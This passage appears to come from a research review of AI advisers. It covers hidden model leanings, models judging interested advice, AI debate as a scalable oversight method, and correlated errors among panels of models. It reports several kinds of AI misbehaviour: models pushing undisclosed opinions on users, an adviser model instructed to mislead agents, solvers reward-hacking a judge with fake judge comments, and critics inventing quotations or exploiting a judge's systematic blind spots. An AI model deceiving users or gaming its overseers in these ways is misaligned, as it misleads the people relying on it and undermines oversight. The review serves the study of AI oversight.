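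Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, studied leanings that models had without being given them in a prompt. They asked six models 220 contested questions on subjects from student debt to software design. They first made each model choose between two opposing answers, and treated its usual choice as its own side. They then asked for help, in fresh conversations, on behalf of users who leaned one way or the other. Two other language models scored the replies.

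When the user described the question as a hypothetical case and leaned against the model's side, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model. Of all the critical replies, 85% did not mention that the model had its own view. A disclosure counted only if both scoring models found it, so the true share of replies without one may be somewhat lower.

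On public policy, three of the models mostly agreed with whichever side the user leaned toward, while Grok 4.6 argued for its own position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies, but for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%.

A common test for bias, which asks a model for the best argument for a given side, would not have detected any of this. When Pradhan and colleagues tried it, every model argued either side at nearly full strength and showed almost no leaning of its own. A more promising test examines the model's internal activity. Ministral 14B followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, but a simple classifier could identify the model's own side from its internal activity with 88% accuracy, compared with a baseline of 53%. Outsiders can run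 this test only on models whose internal workings are available to them.

These questions have no correct answers, so the study cannot measure how far the advice was from the truth. It does show that a model's leaning can affect which arguments a user hears. The strength of the leaning varied with the model and the subject, so a user cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models as senders, rewarding them when another model moved towards a target position on a debate topic. A small model with about 3 billion parameters became roughly as persuasive as much larger ones, including with receivers it had not trained with. The experiment measured persuasion, so it does not show that the trained sender lied more. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model trained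 to influence people would only shift its answers in a simple way that they can undo.

The stated-bias experiment is better evidence of how models respond to a payoff rule in a prompt than of how hidden biases work. Its most useful lesson for the manager is that records of past advice and outcomes can reveal a steady bias.

### Two biased models and one receiver

No published experiment appears to have tested a cheap-talk game in which two or more language models with different biases advise a single receiver. The debate experiments in the next section use two models, but they assign each model an answer to defend instead of a payoff that depends on the receiver's decision.

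The one-sender results suggest that if each model ignored the other and added its own bias to the state, the receiver could find the truth by averaging two reports with equal and opposite biases. As with human senders, averaging would work less well if both models were biased in the same direction.

Human senders in Hong Kong exaggerated well beyond their own biases when they faced an opponent. Models might do the same if their prompts mentioned an opponent, and the simple pattern in their messages would then disappear.

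### Do models discount interested advice?

In the remaining experiments, the receivers are language models. This matters for oversight because a person with too much advice to read may ask another model to weigh it.

Models can take a source's motives into account when the motives are easy to see. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a picture. Each model then saw a number from another player, which was either deliberate advice or the player's real answer, seen in secret. Both models shifted their estimates less towards advice than towards answers seen in secret, and they trusted the other player less when they were competing with that player.

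In a second experiment, people recommended products in finance, property and medicine. The recommenders differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they earned from the recommendation. Wu and colleagues compared the models' judgements with those of an ideal listener who accounts for both. The correlation was above 0.78 for ordinary models and between 0.32 and 0.72 for reasoning models.

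The models did much worse with real material. When they judged products from 300 sponsored advertisements on YouTube, the correlation fell below 0.2. It rose substantially when the prompt drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives, so the models could evidently use this information but often didn't when an advertisement contained many other details. The study dates from 2025, but newer models have shown a similar weakness.

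### Advisers with a hidden aim

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six newer models as agents that had to act, not just answer. The agents had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best deal from listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent them suggestions, under instructions either to help or to mislead. The agents were told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

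Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. The table shows approximate success rates with advice, calculated from the average changes that Robinson and colleagues report.

| | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| "Vigilance harness" | 67% | 74% |

A malicious adviser cut the success rate by about 41 percentage points, even though the agents could usually tell that its advice was bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the suggested actions from −1 to 1, malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. But unless prompted, the agents either did not make this assessment or did not act on it.

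Some of this trust was reasonable, since nothing in the original prompt suggested that the adviser might lie. A warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered less than half of the loss. Receivers in most of the human experiments knew the sender's bias, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

The harness did better. It prompts the model separately for the adviser's recommendation, a rating of that action, and the action the model would take without advice. It also keeps a running trust score for the adviser, which starts at 0.5 and rises or falls with the rating of each suggestion. If the model and the adviser disagree, the harness follows the adviser only when this score is higher than the model's estimated success rate on its own.

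This test is demanding. After one suggestion with a positive rating v, the trust score is 0.5 + v²/4. If a model succeeds 70% of the time alone, the rating must be about 0.9 before the harness will follow the adviser, but ratings of helpful suggestions averaged only 0.54. This helps explain why, in the last row of the table, agents with the harness did about as well with a malicious or helpful adviser as they would have done with none. By these averages, the harness kept only about 3 of the 20 percentage points gained from good advice, although Robinson and colleagues say that it largely keeps the benefit.

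The experiment used only 24 tasks, and an adviser whose goal is to make the agent fail is more extreme than most biased senders. The results still show a difficulty, because the safeguards protected the agents from bad advice mainly by making them ignore advice in general.

### When several sources disagree

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The researchers wrote all the messages, so the sources did not respond to each other as rival senders would. In the main comparison, one analyst disagreed with everyone else, and the researchers varied the evidence behind the analyst's claim.

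Some of the analyst's statistics were impossible. For example, the analyst might estimate from 2,400 customers that 75% had stayed, with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points. With a sample that size, the margin should be almost 2 points. The models spotted the problem at least 95% of the time when they reviewed this claim by itself.

In the group conversation, however, the impossible statistics were almost as persuasive as valid ones. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence on a scale where 0 means the model's estimate matched the other sources' average and 1 means it matched the analyst's figure. They also tested giving the models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for.

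| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

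The checklist reduced trust in valid statistics for three models, but it widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics for all six. Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that it made models sceptical of everything is therefore too harsh. A checklist like this may help when the user already knows what kind of error to expect, but users often don't.

Sometimes a model noticed the problem and used the figure anyway. In one case, most sources put customer retention at around 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the margin of error looked suspicious, but still estimated 52% to 55%. The researchers also varied whether the conversation revealed the sources' conflicts of interest, but their main results average across those conditions. The study therefore shows how models respond to poor evidence, but provides little information about how they respond to a source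 with a conflict of interest.

Models' answers do depend on who makes a claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and organisations. The models generally preferred claims from a government agency to those from a newspaper, and preferred both to claims from private individuals or social media users.

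Repetition could reverse this order. When the same social media user's claim appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's. When two different users backed a claim that appeared only once, the models still preferred the government's claim. They apparently responded more to how often a claim appeared than to how many people supported it. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

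This is a problem for anyone who uses a model to combine advice from several AI systems. An adviser that repeats itself could outweigh a better source, and two advisers that copied the same text could count for more than they should. Schuster and colleagues used extra training to reduce the effect of repetition by up to 79%, but they tested this on only one small model.

Satla and Nagaraj (2026) found in *Labels, Sources and Routes* that models rated the same text about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when told it was their own work rather than another model's. That difference is very small compared with the effects of malicious advice or repetition.

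### Why models adopt answers they would reject

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) give a more general account of how models use a suggested answer. They ran more than ten million trials with twelve models, on problems from arithmetic to genetics, and measured how likely a model was to give each answer before and after it saw a suggestion.

Their rule can be written in terms of odds:

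odds after the suggestion = (odds before)ʷ × k.

The odds compare the suggested answer with the correct one, k is the strength of the suggestion, and w is the weight the model gives its own earlier view. A receiver who reasons correctly has w = 1. On arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 for the models, so they gave too little weight to their earlier views.

Suppose the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. Without advice, a model has a 60% chance of answering 127, a 30% chance of answering 137, and a 3% chance of answering 138. It then receives a suggestion of strength 4.

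| Suggested answer | Odds against 127 before | Odds after, if w is 1 | Odds after, if w is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 138 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A receiver with a weight of 1 would reject 138, since odds below 1 favour the correct answer. A model with a weight of 0.4 would accept it. These figures are only an illustration, but they show how a model can accept a wrong answer that it almost never gives when working alone.

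Being able to check a suggestion often did not keep models from adopting a wrong one. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a suggested answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. Robinson and colleagues' agents showed the same gap between judging advice and using it. A separate checking step is therefore useful only if its result controls the decision.

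The same suggestions could also help a weak model and harm a strong one. Following a source that is right 70% of the time raises the accuracy of a model that is right half the time, but lowers the accuracy of one that is right 90% of the time.

The table also shows that the more persuasive wrong answer was 137, the mistake the model was already inclined to make. Throughout their experiments, Kawada and Kellis found that, for the same number of errors, a source did more damage when its mistakes resembled the receiver's own. A model that weighs other systems' advice may therefore be least able to catch the mistakes of systems similar to itself.

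## Two AIs arguing opposite sides before a judge

In most of the experiments in the last section, the model that took advice heard from one adviser, and nobody argued against the advice. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers before a judge, so someone always argues against each answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

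### A game with exactly opposed senders

In the terms of the earlier games, the debaters are senders and the judge is the receiver. Suppose the manager wants to know whether her software change is safe. One AI must argue that it is, and the other that it isn't. If she is 70% confident at the end that the change is safe, the first debater scores 0.7 and the second scores 0.3. The scores always add up to 1, so one debater can gain only if the other loses.

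Assigning sides removes several problems of natural biases. The manager knows exactly which way each debater leans. Two systems from the same developer might both have a reason to call the change safe, but here one of them has to look for the danger. The debaters cannot both raise their scores by agreeing on a story, because the total is fixed. A judge who trusts the AIs too much is also misled less, because the judge cannot believe two opposite answers.

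The AI assigned to "safe" will call the change safe whether or not it is. Neither debater's score depends on the truth, so their conclusions alone carry no information, as in Zhang and Bayer's proof. The judge can learn only from their arguments. Debate therefore relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If one debater claims that a test covers the new code, the other can point to a line that the test misses. The manager can check that line even if she cannot check the whole program.

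Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues one assigned answer to the judge. It stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates a model's answer without hearing from an opponent. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. If the judge follows a consultant who is right with probability R and one who is wrong with probability W, she reaches the right answer with probability

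½R + ½(1 − W) = ½ + ½(R − W).

If a judge always believes the consultant, she is right half the time. A more persuasive consultant doesn't improve a judge's accuracy if R and W rise by the same amount.

### Mixed results up to 2024

The experiments up to 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because the AI debaters in them were much weaker than current models. In many of them, the debaters had read a short story and the judge had not. Debaters could show the judge certified quotations from the story, as Julian Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. They could withhold quotations but not fake them, so these debates were partly disclosure games. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two rounds of argument did not help human judges. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that longer debates between skilled humans did help, and Akbir Khan and colleagues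 found the same for AI debaters in 2024. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training the debaters raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the judge see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

### Human judges and a current debater

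In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people recruited online. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 served as both debaters and as the consultant. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. For each of 100 subtopics, the researchers wrote one true and one false statement and assigned a debater to each. The debaters spoke at the same time, in three turns of up to 100 words.

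Carro and colleagues also recruited judges so that about half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a wrong one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to accept a false statement about how the United States regulated them. Each judge picked a statement, read one debate and picked again.

| Human judges | Right before | Right after | p-value |
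|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The p-values allow for the large number of comparisons. Debate significantly improved accuracy and consultancy did not, although consultancy did make judges more confident.

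The size of the improvement is less certain than the first two rows suggest. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges in the debate condition, 38 of whom were right at first and 53 at the end. That group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its rise may be a return to normal after an unlucky start. Its final score is about nine points above the consultancy group's, a difference that chance could produce in groups of this size.

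Another group read the same kind of debate before discussing it with other judges. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate. An unlucky start cannot explain this gain, but it was not significant by itself (p = 0.118). Across both groups, accuracy rose from about 47% to 61%. The debates therefore seem likely to have helped, but the judges were still wrong about four times in ten afterward.

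Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. They asked one group about a different subtopic after the debate, and 58.4% of the answers were right, which was not significantly better than chance (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). They point out that this is almost the same as the 57.6% in the ordinary debate group. But the difference between the two groups is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction, so the result doesn't establish that the benefit carried over in full.

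Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, 75% were right, but only 28% of judges were that confident. A company with access to better judges could act on the confident verdicts and refer the other cases to them.

### Several judges voting

Human judges did best with weighted voting, where a more confident judge's vote counts for more. Carro and colleagues got this result by sorting judges who had already answered into groups and counting their votes, without running separate sessions.

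Most of the rise from 45.8% to 65.3% still came from the debate. Voting added about five points to what a single judge achieved after a debate. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. This gives 46% when p is 0.47 and 66% when p is 0.61, roughly the values before and after the debates, and the observed figures are close to these. Voting magnifies whatever tendency the individual judges have, so it would have lowered accuracy if the debates had left most judges wrong.

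Discussion did not help. Judges who talked the debate over in small groups went from 63.0% to 62.2%. People who discussed it with two language models, each assigned to one of the statements, went from 54.3% to 57.1%, not a significant change.

### Weaker models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight language models that rank below Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p-value |
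|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly benefited from the debates. Accuracy fell for the three small models that anyone can download, and Gemma's fell to about the level of guessing. But all the models in the table were far more accurate than the human judges at the start, and most still were at the end, so the results do not show that people are better judges. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so the debates could add little.

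To make the comparison with people fairer, the researchers also told the models judging the debates to hold a correct or mistaken general belief. This lowered their starting accuracy to around 50%. Debate then helped Gemini 2.5 Pro (50.3% to 60.1%) and GPT-4o (53.8% to 60.9%), but not the other three large models. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly became more set in its assigned view: its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was correct and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was mistaken. The judges were told to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so they may have kept their views partly because they were following instructions.

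Voting did not significantly improve the AI judges' results. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs went from 52.5% to 55.3% under weighted voting, and seven copies did not do significantly better than three.

### Judges who disagree about COVID-19

Assigned beliefs are a poor substitute for real ones, particularly on subjects people care about. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to act as judges. The judges assessed specific claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite sources. Judges could ask it questions between rounds.

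| | Debate: before / after | Consultancy: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% / 70.1% | 61.4% / 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% / 71.1% | 63.4% / 56.0% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% / 69.0% | 59.3% / 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 points. Its advantage over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges but only 5 for sceptics, which could be chance (p = 0.2). This difference comes almost entirely from consultancy, which made mainstream judges worse and sceptics better.

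Rahman and colleagues' detailed figures show why consultancy did so badly. Judges reached the right answer in about 84% of sessions in which the consultant argued for it, but they also accepted the wrong answer in about 63% of sessions in which the consultant argued for that. In the formula above, R is 0.84 and W is 0.63, which gives an accuracy of about 61%. The judges could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still followed most of the bad advice.

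Debate mainly helped judges who started with the right answer to keep it. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 23% of consultancy sessions and 9% of debates. Debate also made judges' confidence match their accuracy more closely. On a standard measure of the error in stated probabilities, where lower is better, judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

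Models also judged these debates. With no special instructions, they were right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. When the researchers gave them the background and beliefs of particular human judges, they were right 78.5% of the time. These results are more encouraging than Carro and colleagues' results with assigned beliefs, possibly because the COVID-19 debaters drew on sources, which gave the judges information they might not have had.

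### When the adviser is usually right

Comparing debate with consultancy can make debate look better than it is, because a consultant who is wrong half the time is much worse than a typical AI adviser. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic error rate. Its 192 participants each answered four hard questions on law, medicine and an invented language with help from an older OpenAI model. They knew the model was right most of the time, and it was right on three of the four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

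Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and the study found no significant overall benefit. Accepting all the model's answers would have given a score of 75%. The arguments helped when the model was wrong, but they made people less willing to follow it in general, which offset some of the benefit when it was right. This resembles the safeguards for AI agents in the last section, which blocked bad advice partly by blocking all advice. The manager should therefore expect most from debate when she has real doubts about her AI system's answer, and least when the system is nearly always right.

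### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did not force any model to defend a wrong answer. One model solves a problem, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. In the comparison protocol, the solver defends its own answer and there is no critic. This is a tougher comparison than ordinary consultancy because the solver never has to argue for an answer it would reject.

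Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate could supply better rewards for training a model stronger than its judge. They used five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where a computer can check the answers. They scored the judge's verdicts with equal weight on right and wrong solutions, so a judge gains nothing by approving everything.

| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic |
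|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that benefited, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. On the programming problems, a second consultant who also defended the solution did not help the judge as much as an independent check did.

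Elasky and colleagues explain the split by saying that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. Neither condition held in the last two pairs. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31% and mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later version that added mathematics problems, describes the dividing line as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

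Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument left the verdict unchanged in at least 94% of cases, so an answer and one independent critique may be enough for a single decision.

### Training models to win debates

Judging a single answer more accurately does not guarantee better training, because a model that trains for thousands of steps can discover which mistakes its judge makes and produce answers that exploit them. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debate opponent could prevent it.

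Researchers trained a Google model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as its judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic argued before the vote that the solution was wrong, and its reward was the remaining share. The same model played both roles and learned from both. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

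Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and by 60% through training it did this in almost every solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks and its accuracy stayed near its peak.

Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the right answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important, because on questions without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training. The debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate, which may explain part of that stability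 but would not explain the higher peak.

Prompts had little lasting influence on the trained models. Solvers told to give wrong answers did so at first, but soon learned to ignore the instruction because right answers won more often. One version of the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. But it was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solver was wrong, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct and behaved just like a critic told to present the strongest evidence against the solution.

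### How debaters exploit the judge

These good results depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because length impressed the judge. With limits of 50 to 150 words the game stayed balanced, although a short critique may leave out explanation that would help an honest critic. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless somebody restricts them.

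The paper also describes a concurrent experiment with a similar design, in which the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse. That experiment used easier problems, which the model could mostly solve before training. The two results conflict less than they seem to, since the solver improved in both experiments and both showed that a critic will mislead the judge if it can.

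A weaker judge made the problem worse. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered, critics invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the question and wrote in capital letters. Letting the solver reply offset much of the damage, although the solver used capital letters too. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained very small models on a more elaborate form of debate. The models learned to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses or stopped conveying useful information.

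It is unclear how much the critic needs to train, if at all. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and keeping those the judge rated highest. On programming problems, this selection lowered accuracy when the judge worked alone, and adding a critic reversed the effect. Selecting the most effective critiques as well made no measurable difference. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, however, a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. Selection can only find tricks that a model already sometimes produces, whereas training can teach it new ones, so a fixed critic may fall behind the solver over a long training run.

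Carro and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that systematic errors by judges can let dishonest debaters win. A judge who makes occasional random mistakes will still reward honesty on average. But if she is always wrong in the same way about 5 kinds of claim in 100, a debater who has learned which five can build its case on them. A weakness that affects few ordinary questions could then decide most debates. Voudouris and colleagues suggest juries with varied members, because a trick that works on one judge may fail on another. Carro and colleagues' debaters had to defend fixed statements, so their experiment does not show how people would fare against an opponent that could choose its claims to exploit their mistakes.

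### One side has to argue for a falsehood

When two natural opponents give the same answer, their agreement is good evidence that the answer is right. Debaters with assigned sides never agree, so the judge loses that evidence and always hears a capable defence of a wrong answer, which some judges believe. In the COVID-19 debates, mainstream judges who started with the right answer gave it up about 13% of the time.

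Experiments with current models may understate this danger. Carro and colleagues expected debaters trained to be truthful to drift towards the same position, so they instructed each one to keep a consistent position. If such models argue less well for falsehoods, the experiments make truth look easier to defend than it would be against a deceptive system. Training models to win on whichever side they are assigned would remove this advantage, but would also give them practice in misleading people.

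A critic who can agree avoids this problem, but then the judge may hear no opposing argument. Elasky and colleagues' critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions, and in those cases nobody argued against the answer. A possible fix for both problems is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this on problems with known answers, and the critic learned slowly. A separate test showed that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so it had more difficulty persuading the judge of the truth than recognising it.

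Assigning sides also limits the judge to the answers someone thought to assign. If one AI must argue for releasing the software on Monday and the other for cancelling it, neither has a reason to mention that another week of testing would be better than either option.

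## Panels of AI advisers: shared errors and pressure to conform

Instead of assigning sides, the manager could ask several AI systems the same open question and compare their answers. But a panel is useful only if its members make different mistakes. In most of the human experiments, the senders knew the state and chose their messages separately, so any false message was deliberate. AI advisers can make honest mistakes, and several can make the same one.

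### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose two AI advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%. So they agree on 58% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 84% of the time.

Now suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.4, where 0 means the mistakes are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. Both advisers are right on 57% of questions and both are wrong on 17%. They agree more often, on 75% of questions, but only 77% of those answers are right. The manager could already be 70% confident after hearing one adviser, so the second adviser's agreement adds about 7 percentage points, compared with 14 when the errors are unrelated.

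For larger panels, researchers use a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. It gives the number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent advisers that would be as informative as the actual panel:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Here n is the number of advisers and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two. If each adviser's error has variance v, the error of their average has variance v/n when the errors are independent and v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n when they are correlated. The formula gives the number of independent advisers whose average would be as precise as the panel's.

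Nine advisers with a correlation of 0.4 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4) = 9 / 4.2, or about 2.1 independent votes. A hundred would count as about 2.46, and no panel with that correlation can exceed 1 / 0.4 = 2.5.

Shared errors also make advisers less likely to disagree, so the user gets less warning of a mistake. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. When their errors are independent, at least two advisers take each side on about 95% of questions. When a hidden factor with a correlation of 0.5 links their answers, this happens on only 63% of questions. All 14 advisers are then wrong on about 1.5% of questions, compared with one in 20 million when their errors are independent.

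### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers measure shared mistakes in several ways, not all of which fit the formula. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

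Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. This measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it cannot serve as r in the formula. But it matters for voting, because wrong answers are most likely to win when models agree on them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

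Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so high agreement between good models means little. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

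where expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would show. Different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the calculation uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its top choice.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. This is a problem for oversight, because people most need one AI to check another when the mistakes are too hard for people to find themselves.

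*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used the ordinary correlation that the formula requires. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the one most of 100 people had given. Kohli marked each model right or wrong on each of 1,000 questions and correlated these marks for every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.39, which means the nine models amount to 2.2 effective votes.

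The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped.

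Some of this correlation may come from ambiguous questions. Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed, and a model that preferred the minority reading counted as wrong. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 votes on a separate test in which the models chose the better of two responses.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every member. The formula for effective votes ignores differences in accuracy, so it cannot predict whether a panel will beat its best member. A user without an answer key may not know which member is best anyway.

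Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the average correlation between pairs also does not determine how often a whole panel fails. For example, three advisers might face four equally common kinds of question. All three fail on one kind, and a different adviser fails alone on each of the other three kinds. Each adviser is wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, just as if their errors were unrelated. The formula therefore gives the panel three full votes. But all three fail together on a quarter of questions, twice as often as independent advisers would.

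Chen found a similar pattern in real models. In a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, every model failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so no way of voting or choosing among their answers could have solved them. This shared failure rate of 5.2% is about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, though the exact multiple is uncertain because it depends on only 17 problems.

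### Does it help to use different developers?

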